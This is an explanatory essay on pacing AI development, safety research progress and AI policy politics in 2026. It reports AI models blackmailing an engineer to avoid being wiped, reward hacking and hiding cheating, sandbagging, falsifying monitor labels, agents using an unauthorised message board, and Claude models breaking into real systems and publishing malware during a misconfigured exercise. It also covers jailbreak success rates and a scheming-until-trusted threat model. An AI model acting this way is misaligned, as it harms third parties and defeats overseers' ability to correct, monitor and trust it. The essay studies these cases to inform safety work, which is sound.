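People who want a slowdown disagree about whether to limit the inputs to research or to block particular models. Amodei prefers blocking models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety and security. OpenAI's leaders proposed something similar in late November. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), developers would have to show at each of a series of thresholds that their safeguards were adequate, starting with how well people can monitor the model. The proposal doesn't specify the thresholds or what would count as passing.

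Blocking is attractive because it slows dangerous work, lets safe work continue, and rewards caution. In August, Lifland and colleagues gave the example of companies agreeing to use AI algorithms that are safer but ten times less efficient. A limit on risk would give companies a reason to do this, because the safer algorithms would lower each company's measured risk. A cap on computing power would give them no such reason, and less efficient algorithms would make the cap more restrictive.

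The AI Futures Project nevertheless opposes relying on this method now. A safety case is a company's argument that a model will not cause harm or escape human control. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on judgement while under great pressure to let development continue, and companies might carry on as before with official approval.

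Westover also thinks that such a rule would act too late. A driver heading for a cliff shouldn't wait until the edge to brake, even with a perfect map, because the brakes may be weak. A company may also be dangerous before it deploys anything, since thieves can steal its algorithms. And slowing down today shows rivals that a company is serious, which is hard to do with a promise to stop later. Westover would start with a blunt rule, such as a six-month waiting period or a cap on companies' research computing spending at 10% of its level at the end of 2026.

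Caps also require judgement, because somebody has to decide which work makes AI more capable. Larsen and Dean concede that they can't draw the line precisely. They would count any work that improves capabilities, even if it also makes AI safer. This would prevent companies from evading the cap by relabelling their research as safety work, but some useful safety research would use up part of the cap.

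Each company would log everything its chips do, sort the jobs into categories and publish the totals, and an outside auditor would check them. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that waiting periods need the same records, because a company could secretly run the forbidden model on unmonitored chips. A company could evade an outright ban in the same way, so both sides of the dispute have a reason to build the auditing system first.

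They can also use the two methods together. A fixed cap or waiting period would gain some time even if the auditors were weak, and the auditors could still block a clearly unsafe model. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), Lifland and Romeo Dean would combine a cap with a waiting period for a different reason. The cap slows research immediately, while the waiting period has more effect later, once AI systems do most of the research. They rate caps as equally good or slightly better, and would support whichever was much easier to pass. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic prefers to stop companies from using risky models internally, which is a form of blocking but acts on the same part of the loop as a waiting period.

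### The model OpenAI didn't release

OpenAI has already blocked one of its models on these grounds. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what people asked it to do without checking with them.

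These faults were closely related to the model's main selling point. OpenAI expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at handling tasks without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) adds that the model had become more persistent, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour. Persistence makes a model more useful, but it can also lead the model to bypass restrictions it should respect.

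The decision shows that alignment tests can stop a release at a leading company, even during a race and without a law. It is much less clear that it delayed the development of more capable AI. GPT-6 Astra was already on sale, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers waited two months at most for a better model. In the meantime, the company could keep doing research. Cancelling a release slows the loop only if the company also stops using the model internally, or if fixing the model takes researchers and chips away from building the next one. Cancelling might also speed research up a little by freeing chips that would have served customers.

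Governments can also hold up a model's release. In June, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approve access customer by customer because of security concerns, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). A staggered release can protect the public from misuse while defenders prepare, but it does little about recursive self-improvement, which happens inside the company. OpenAI says it has also paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, which affects self-improvement directly.

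### What the time is worth

Delay doesn't make AI safer by itself. In September Amodei recalled that people who proposed a pause in 2023 could not say what they would do with the extra time. Models then were too weak to deceive anyone competently, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn much more from today's models, and that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

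By the AI Futures Project's estimates, Anthropic's voluntary steps would gain four weeks, far less than Amodei asks for. Even a mandatory waiting period of 60 to 90 days would gain less than half a year, and only the 15% cap would reach the low end of his range. Lifland thinks that a year or two would not be enough either, and that making the risk very small would take many years. On that view, a short delay is mainly useful for negotiating a longer one.

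An economic model suggests that how companies use their chips could matter more than when AI reaches a given level of capability. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), by the economist Li Gan, models a company that divides its computing power among making AI more capable, making it safer and serving customers. In the model, moving chips from customers to safety research, mostly early on, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is smaller, without delaying AI's capabilities. The best rule Gan tested that also slowed capability research lowered the probability by less than one additional percentage point.

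These figures come from assumptions about how quickly safety research reduces danger, which nobody has measured. Gan's model also limits how long a regulator may delay any capability, so it can't show that a delay of many years would be useless. But it does show that a company could do more safety work without slowing down. Extra chips may help safety researchers more than an extra month if they are short of chips, but they need the extra time if they have to see how one generation of models fails before they can make the next one safe.

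*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues that a pause that comes too early may gain no time in the critical period, and recommends controls that a regulator can tighten or loosen. Developers may also catch up after a delay. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* says that a restriction on training leads to unusually rapid progress later only if the restriction ends suddenly or people evade it, and only if progress can return to where it would have been without the restriction. A company under a cap could move its chips back to research the day the cap ended, but it would not instantly recover the experiments it had missed. Raising the cap gradually would avoid most of the jump in progress.

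If rivals don't slow down, a company can delay the first dangerous system by no more than its own lead. If it is three months ahead and waits four, a rival builds the first such system three months later than the company would have. A company in second place gains no time by waiting, unless others follow its example or learn less from its models. A law avoids this problem among companies in the same country. Against foreign rivals, American companies can wait longer together than any one of them can alone. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) thinks they have room to do so because the US has about nine times as much AI computing power as China.

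Delaying AI would postpone its benefits as well as its dangers. About 60 million people die every year. If AI would save a tenth of them, a year's delay would mean six million deaths that AI could have prevented. With eight billion people alive, the delay would still save more lives than it lost if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points. If a year or two could "greatly reduce" the risk, as Amodei hopes, the reduction would easily exceed that threshold. It would not if safety researchers learned nothing during the delay.

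## Whether technical safety work makes measurable progress

Extra time helps only if safety researchers use it to learn something, and for years they had no good way to tell whether they were. Holden Karnofsky said in a July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours that this had changed. He recalled that around 2016, anyone who wanted to help could either theorise about AI systems that didn't exist yet or try to persuade other people to worry. He was then at Open Philanthropy, which funded both, and he had no idea how the work was going. By 2025 he could list 39 projects with clear goals, and he said that if such work succeeded, people would know it had.

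Karnofsky works at Anthropic and has a large financial stake in it through his wife. Many of the projects he lists are the kind of work AI companies do, so the list is also an argument for joining one. But outsiders can judge a project by its results, which they can't do with his impressions of what rival executives say in private.

### Five of the 39 projects

One technical safety project is to reduce reward hacking, where an AI gets credit for a task without doing it. A model that has to write an app, for example, may write the expected answers into the code so that the app seems to work. Karnofsky describes an odd remedy that apparently helps, in which developers tell the model during training that such tricks are fine and tell it afterwards that they aren't, so that training doesn't teach it to disobey. A successful team can show that its model cheats less often on tests, but the model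 may only have learned to hide its cheating better. Karnofsky thinks today's models are clumsy enough for researchers to put some limit on this hidden cheating.

Researchers can also train a model to deceive people and then try to detect the deception. They call such a model a "model organism", after the mice and flies that biologists study. Because they planted the deception, they can count how often a detector finds it. Deception that arises by accident may look different, so a good score on planted deception is encouraging but not conclusive.

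A related project tests whether a model can pretend to be less capable than it is. Finding that it can would be discouraging but useful, because regulators would know not to trust tests in which a model fails to do something dangerous.

Security teams can try to stop anyone from training a model to be secretly loyal to, for instance, the head of the company that built it. Other people then test the defences by attacking them. If the attacks fail, an AI-assisted power grab becomes less likely, but the model could still have unintended aims.

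Results are easiest to score for classifiers that block jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into giving forbidden help. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by a security start-up, estimates that a single attempt to get help with biological weapons succeeds 2.9% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success against Astra in 24 tries, so OpenAI also has to detect people who keep trying.

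All five projects have checkable results. The value of those results depends on whether an improvement on a test carries over to untested situations.

### The "Teaching Claude Why" experiment

In 2025 Anthropic placed AI models from several companies in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model that handles email learns that an engineer is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Some models, including Claude, threatened to reveal the affair. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigates why Claude did this and how to train it not to.

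They suspected that the safety training had a gap, because nearly all of it consisted of conversations, while in the dilemmas the model acted by itself with software tools. In that unfamiliar setting, the model seemed to treat the situation as the start of a dramatic story and behave like an AI in science fiction. It misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

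To test remedies, Kutasov and colleagues gave older Claude models extra training. These models had finished their basic training before Anthropic published the dilemmas, so the data for that training couldn't have included descriptions of them. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option after the extra training, averaged over three dilemmas about blackmail, sabotaging research and framing somebody for a crime. A token is a word or part of a word.

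| Extra training | Tokens | Unethical choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI also explains its values | 29 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Conversations in which the AI advises a person facing a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Thousands of examples of good behaviour had little effect until they included good reasons for that behaviour. The advice conversations worked as well as the largest set of dilemmas and used 1/28 as much text, even though the AI in them never faces a dilemma itself. The quality of the conversations mattered a lot. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without this rewriting, the rate was 19%.

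Another method was to train models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail, but training on a large set of these texts cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning, the stage in which developers reward a model for good results.

The most important comparison used a separate automated audit for many kinds of misbehaviour. Models trained on dilemmas like those in the test did no better on this audit, while the model trained on advice did. Anthropic had already seen a version of this in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model it sold. After training on similar dilemmas, the model almost never blackmailed anyone, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Training on the test can therefore make matters worse, because most of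 the misbehaviour remains but the test no longer reveals it.

This is the kind of progress Karnofsky describes. Researchers found a fault, worked out a probable cause, compared remedies and distinguished a narrow fix from a broad one. But Anthropic ran the experiment with its own tests on its own models, mostly the smaller ones. Kutasov and colleagues don't think their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. They also say their audits can't rule out situations in which Claude would do something catastrophic.

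### How far good behaviour spreads

OpenAI also found that rewarding a model for traits such as truthfulness improved its behaviour on several other alignment tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, repeated the work with public tools because OpenAI had not released its training data. They got the same result with one small OpenAI model, which also became harder to corrupt by telling it to play a villain. The effect was much weaker in other models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their training examples weren't good enough to teach newer models much, or that those models had less room to improve.

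Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside its models, gives a less encouraging account. In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. That fits the table above, where the obvious method was the one that failed to generalize. Together the two accounts suggest that broad improvement is possible but developers can't yet count on it.

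### How often models cheat

Gray Swan has compared reward hacking in 20 models from different companies, using 25 scenarios in 11 software environments. Each model tries every version five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an AI that had to free space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was using and did not report it.

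| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Some of the strongest models have among the lowest cheating rates in the table, so cheating doesn't seem to be an unavoidable result of making models more capable, and developers' choices probably make a large difference. The comparison can't show which choices matter, because the companies' models differ in many ways. Even a rate of 0.8% means eight cheats per thousand tasks, and a company may give its AI systems far more than a thousand tasks a day.

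Other tests give much higher figures. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking exercises and found cheating in 33% of attempts. With strict instructions and a warning that cheaters would fail, the rate fell to 8.5%. But four models cheated more after a warning, and the cheating shifted from looking up answers online to probing the computers that ran the test. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five leading models tested by the UK's AI Security Institute cheated on similar tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. Progress on Gray Swan's everyday tasks is therefore weak evidence of how a model behaves when its task is hacking.

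Petty cheating may also be a sign of more serious problems. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that an Anthropic study in August found that models that learned to cheat in training later misbehaved more seriously. If so, reducing cheating during training could prevent more harm than the cheating itself causes.

### The break-ins of 2026

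Security tests that went wrong provide the most serious evidence against the optimists. In four incidents, Claude models were assigned to break into a fictional target and retrieve a secret. They were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected, and they broke into real systems.

Anthropic considers the Claude Mythos 5 case the worst. The model wrote throughout that it was in a simulation. It tried to find cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, then found a free email service, opened an account and published malicious software on PyPI, the public library that supplies most Python programs. Fifteen systems installed the software, and the model used a password that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database.

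Anthropic's investigators reran the model from points partway through the incident and changed the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged that it might do harm but carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, assumed it had permission without checking, and attacked.

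Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept saying it was in a simulation. It later decided that it should not have inferred what Claude believed from what Claude wrote. It now concludes that the models interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, and pursued the task recklessly. In these incidents it found no coordination between models, no goal beyond the exercise and no attempt at concealment.

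In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, while looking for a way to cheat on a test. Redwood Research found that the agents had been exchanging messages on an unauthorised board. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in a British test after the testers had deliberately connected it to the internet. Stokel-Walker reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that the British case also involved deception.

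All the Claude models that Anthropic names in its four incidents are newer than Opus 4.5, the first one it trained with the methods from "Teaching Claude Why". Opus 4.5 had a blackmail rate of 0% on the blackmail dilemmas, which is a perfect score. So a perfect score on one kind of dilemma did not rule out dangerous behaviour in another kind of situation, and Anthropic's tests before release did not detect that behaviour. The company had never tried an exercise with no permitted solution and mixed signals about whether it was real.

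Anthropic has now built a simulated version of the exercise. In it, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic never found a single root cause, but it found that adding more alignment exercises to a model's training reduced the model's tendency to twist evidence. A 30% rate is still alarming, and the newer models acted only after stating that they were in a simulation, which was true this time, so nobody knows how they would behave outside one.

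### From behaviour to motives

Some sceptics doubt that any of these tests measure the right thing. The online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by two MIRI researchers, suggests in "Doesn't the Claude chatbot show signs of being aligned?" that training may change a model's apparent preferences while an underlying drive to play a character persists. Nobody can inspect a model's internals well enough to tell whether this has happened.

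Karnofsky accepts a version of this problem. He thinks the best strategy for an AI that wanted to take over might be to stay helpful and honest until people had put it in charge of nearly everything. Such an AI and a truly aligned one would both have excellent records on every behavioural test.

Current models don't behave like a patient schemer, since they cheat in ways people can catch. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger, posting as evhub (2025), called most current language models "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about future ones. People who agree on today's measurements can still disagree about the danger, because they differ on whether methods that work on models whose cheating people can catch will work on models whose cheating they can't.

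Looking inside the models would help to settle this, and it is becoming more urgent. Many safety tests rely on reading the reasoning a model writes down before it acts, and they are the clearest case of safety methods becoming less effective as capabilities improve. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and that OpenAI found a decline in how much it could learn from GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning.

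Interpretability researchers have meanwhile become less ambitious. Lindsey's team used to aim to fully understand how the models work, but now concentrates on research that could help within 18 months. Smith's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a similar change at Google DeepMind in 2025. The new work is easier to measure, as Karnofsky would hope, but two of the leading teams no longer make a complete account of a model's motives their first priority.

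### Whether alignment is impossible

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, thinks no amount of research will solve the problem. In *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (2024), he argues that people can't predict exactly what a more intelligent system will do, because anyone who could would be just as intelligent. He also argues that they can't verify it completely, because the verifier would need verifying too.

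Rice's theorem, from 1953, shows that no general procedure can examine every possible program and always tell whether it will behave in a given way. But engineers can still prove things about a particular program. In 2009, a team in Australia proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. That success is hard to repeat for AI. The team designed seL4 with a proof in mind and could state in formal logic what it should do. Nobody can state "doesn't harm people" that way, and developers train a language model instead of designing each part.

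If a perfect guarantee of safety is impossible, some risk will always remain, as it does with aeroplanes and surgery, but people may still be able to lower it.

Yampolskiy has a better argument than this, which is that a superintelligence would have to stay safe for ever. A plane that crashes kills the people on board, but one failure by a superintelligence could kill everyone, and even a small chance of failure adds up if people keep taking it. If the risk is *r* each year, the chance of at least one catastrophe in *n* years is

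1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*

With a risk of 1% a year, that comes to 63% over a century. For any constant *r* above zero it eventually approaches certainty.

Effort still makes a large difference in this calculation. Cutting the annual risk from 1% to 0.1% lowers the risk over a century from 63% to under 10%. The annual risk could also keep falling as people improve their methods. If it began at 1% and halved every decade, the total chance of catastrophe would be about 18%, however long humanity lasted. Showing that safety work is hopeless therefore requires empirical evidence that the risk can't be reduced.

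Yampolskiy thinks the risk is extremely high, but that view depends on further judgements about what an uncontrolled superintelligence would do. When his book came out, he said that people might never make AI completely safe but could make it safer in proportion to their efforts.

### Leaving the research to AI

Karnofsky and many others hope that AI systems will do most of the alignment research. He thinks that even a few months with AIs of roughly human ability could yield "millions of person-years" of work, and one of his 39 projects is to train AIs for this research. Plan A depends on the same hope. AI resolved many famous mathematical problems in 2026, which makes the hope easier to believe.

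Most alignment research can't be checked as reliably as a formal mathematical proof. A program such as Lean can check every step of a formal proof, so it doesn't matter whether the AI that wrote it is honest. But no program can check that a new training method will keep a superintelligence from turning on people, so a person has to judge the argument and the experiments. An AI that wanted to mislead that person could exploit whatever they overlook.

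AI is already doing well at the kinds of alignment research that can be scored automatically. In an experiment described in Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude worked on ten kinds of failure, such as deception, flattery and violations of privacy. It searched the literature, proposed methods and training data, and used them to train models. For all ten, it improved the models' scores on public tests without making the models less capable.

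But Anthropic concedes in the same report that measuring the success of alignment research is much harder than measuring common failures. An automated researcher that works to raise a test score also risks repeating the mistake that "Teaching Claude Why" exposed, where scores improved and behaviour elsewhere did not, and it could do so very quickly and on a large scale. According to Four Signals' *Anthropic’s Claude fixed all 10 alignment failures* (2026), Claude also tried to cheat 2.4% of the time. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists cases in which models from several developers sabotaged code or falsified the labels used to monitor other AIs.

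AI will therefore probably speed up the checkable parts of alignment research first, such as finding planted deception or security holes. That would help considerably, but a company might see rapid progress on those parts and wrongly conclude that it has made equal progress on the rest. Separate audits that the automated researcher can't see while it works would be one way to check.

### How many people work on it

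Stephen McAleese estimated in September 2025 that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety, twice as many as in 2022. The estimate is rough because it relies on guesses about how many people at each organisation do such work, and it is more than a year old. Companies have since moved more researchers into safety, and AI systems now do part of the work, so headcount is now a worse measure of effort.

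Reliable spending totals are even harder to find, because the companies don't routinely publish how much of their money and computing power goes to safety. The audited disclosures that Lifland proposes would supply the figure for computing power.

Even if McAleese's estimate is now only half the true number, the field is small for a problem of this size. If it has 600 people, another 600 would double it. More than twice that many employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July.

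## Whether public pressure changes law and policy

Safety researchers can find a fault in a model, but they can't make a company fix it before the model goes on sale. A government can, so the case for helplessness depends on politics not responding to public pressure. Wiblin, by contrast, thinks the general public could affect the outcome more than the AI companies do, because politicians fear voters, and above all fear being blamed for a disaster that somebody had warned them about.

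### From opinion to enforcement

For Wiblin to be right, five things have to happen in order. People have to want AI restrained. They have to care about this enough, relative to other issues, for it to affect how they vote. Politicians have to believe that they could lose office over it. They have to pass a law that addresses what voters feared. Finally, officials have to enforce that law against companies that know far more about their own products than any inspector does.

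Public pressure can fail at every stage. People may dislike AI but vote on other issues, such as food prices, and a politician in a safe seat can ignore them. Lobbyists may weaken a bill, a governor or president may veto it, and if it becomes law, an agency without enough experts may never enforce it.

Even a very large majority can fail to change policy if few of its members vote on the issue. Suppose 64% of voters think AI is developing too fast and 8% think it is developing too slowly. If one in 200 of the first group would switch candidates over the issue, they make up 0.32% of the electorate, compared with 0.8% if one in ten of the second group would switch. A politician seeking re-election should then side with the smaller group, because opposing it would lose more votes.

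### How much voters care

The 64% and 8% figures come from an AP-NORC poll of American adults published on 8 October 2026, in which majorities of both parties said "too fast". In a Quinnipiac poll the month before, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Jacob Coxon resigned that same month, when the subject was widely covered in the news, and "somewhat concerned" could describe a person who rarely thinks about it.

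Salience is much lower, though how low depends on the poll question. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) collects two polls from just before the midterms. *国际观察丨美国中期选举* (Huang, 2026) cites a ranking by the Pew Research Center. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports what the Republican polling firm Cygnal found after the elections. An exit poll quoted in *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) seems to contradict all of them.

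| Poll | What it measured | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|
| *New York Times*/Siena | Most important issue, in the voter's own words | Under 0.5%, joint 19th |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Most important problem facing the country | 3% |
| Pew | Importance of 16 issues | 11th |
| Cygnal | What drove the vote | 1%, last |
| NBC exit poll | Whether AI and data centres were a factor | 56% "crucial" or "major" |

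The first figure counts only people who chose AI over every other issue, and even the economy was chosen by only 22%. NBC asked about AI directly, so voters could call it a major factor and also say that of health care and immigration. NBC also combined AI with data centres, which many people associate with their electricity bills. The first figure therefore understates AI's influence on votes, and NBC's probably overstates it. If 0.5% of voters switched from one candidate to the other because of AI, the margin would move by one percentage point, which would change the result only in a very close race.

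But a politician who overestimates the threat will still respond to it, and the campaigns behaved as if AI moved votes. Hashim and colleagues found that the Democrats' House campaign committee mentioned AI or data centres in its messaging for almost half of the key battleground races. Technology and AI ranked sixth among the topics Democrats spent the most on advertising, ahead of crime. Hashim and colleagues add that abortion and gun safety have never been among most voters' top five issues, yet the minority who vote on them can swing elections.

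### What the state laws lost on the way

Public pressure has had its clearest success in blocking a law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on states enforcing their own AI laws. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium. Opposition was weaker than that margin suggests, since even Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main champion in the Senate, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to lose. Much of the opposition came from state attorneys general, Republican governors, child-safety groups and musicians who wanted to keep a Tennessee law against imitating their voices. They cared a great deal about their own part of the issue, and few of them were thinking about superintelligence.

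Passing a law has been harder. In 2024 California's legislature approved SB 1047, which covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down, hire outside auditors every year and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Polls found most Californians in favour, although critics said the questions were slanted. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it singled out the most expensive models whether or not anyone used them for something risky.

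A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, issue a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about serious incidents, and they may not punish whistleblowers. An earlier version of the bill also required outside audits from 2030, but the final law left this out too.

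New York followed a similar course. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. The act takes effect in January 2027.

| Provision | SB 1047, vetoed | SB 53, signed | RAISE, as first passed | RAISE, as agreed with Hochul |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
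| Report serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Hold back a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Be able to shut the model down | Yes | No | No | No |
| Largest fine | 30% of the cost of the computing power used for training | $1 million | $30 million | $3 million |

In both states, campaigners got a law, but without the provision that could have kept dangerous models off the market. Legislators were willing to include that provision, but the governors were not.

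Opponents of state AI laws have kept trying to override them at the federal level. Late in 2025 they failed to add a ban on such laws to the annual defence bill. Trump then directed the Justice Department by executive order to challenge the laws in court. The privacy group EPIC has contested every such move since, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

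In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would suspend state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's complaint that the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Even so, supporters of a federal override were offering much more than in 2025, when they wanted to suspend state laws for ten years and proposed no federal safety rules to replace them. They now asked for three years and offered twice-yearly audits of the leading companies.

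### AI in the November midterms

Both sides of this dispute spent heavily on the congressional elections of 3 November through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national law to replace state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the money as a way to block state rules and punish the lawmakers who push them. The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards, and Anthropic gave $40 million to its nonprofit arm. Because a good deal of the "pro-safety" money also came from an AI company, it is poor evidence of what the public wants.

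*AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 seats, based on Molly White's tracker. Gage, using a different tracker, puts the total at $72.3 million, of which groups favouring stricter rules spent $44.4 million.

The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York, where Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, was running for Congress. Leading the Future, the industry's network, spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million in support. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. Bores said afterwards that the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

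In the general election, Leading the Future lost all three competitive races that Gage lists. It spent $4.8 million on one of them, supporting the Republican Darline Graham for the Senate in South Carolina. Graham's Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) finds that most of the AI and cryptocurrency industries' combined spending in competitive races went to losing candidates.

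The election results don't clearly show that voters punished candidates for being friendly to the AI industry. Two smaller groups that campaign against AI money listed 11 targets between them, or ten people, since Senator Jon Husted of Ohio was on both lists. All ten lost, but nine were Republicans in a year when Democrats captured more than 40 House seats.

Public First's results are a better test because it backed candidates from both parties. Of the supported candidates Gage names, all four Democrats won, including Wiener, but four of the five Republicans lost. If support for AI safety had been decisive, the Republicans should have done better, so party seems to have mattered far more.

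Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judges that AI did not decide people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Miyazaki and Thompson (2026), in *Inside AI's election news diet*, call a similar verdict uncontroversial. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democratic victory partly to anxiety about AI. Both views can be true if AI made voters a little angrier about jobs, bills and corruption, which they were already voting on. Andrew Mamo, who advised several Democratic campaigns, told *Newsweek* that voters felt the world was moving faster and slipping out of their control, rather than anger at any one thing AI had done.

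Local ballot measures were different because people voted on the issue directly and politicians could not weaken the decision. Supporters of restricting data centres won 40 of 41. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) adds that Democrats who took a hard line on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia. Goldman Sachs warned investors that temporary bans could affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data-centre capacity.

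Votes against new data centres could slow AI more than any safety law has if they left companies with fewer chips for research. Slowing AI was not the main aim, though. According to Huang, just over 40% of voters oppose new data centres in the country as a whole, while more than 70% oppose them near their own community. Many people evidently object to the location, and a company can answer that objection by building somewhere else.

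The election has also changed what Congress might do. Hashim thinks members will be less afraid of the industry's money now that its spending has failed so publicly, and he expects companies to soften their opposition. The morning after the election, he estimated that Democrats could have 56 senators. They would then need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require, and 11 to override a presidential veto.

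Democrats may not agree on a bill, either. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, expect divisions, because many different kinds of Democrat won and each has to show voters some improvement in their daily lives by 2028. That favors a cap on electricity bills over a rule against recursive self-improvement, because voters would see no change if the rule worked.

### The White House from June to November

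The Trump administration had begun to take more interest in frontier models before the September uproar. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order asking companies to give the government access to advanced models a month before release. The period was 90 days in an earlier draft (Defense One, *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order*, 2026). A consultant quoted by PPC Land says that Trump put off signing the stricter version after industry figures objected, including David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the final order, according to Fortune (2026).

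On 14 September Trump called the fear that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax". About two weeks later he and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, audits and oversight by their boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Amodei says the accord also recommended something close to the embedded evaluators he had proposed. The accord is voluntary, though Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force.

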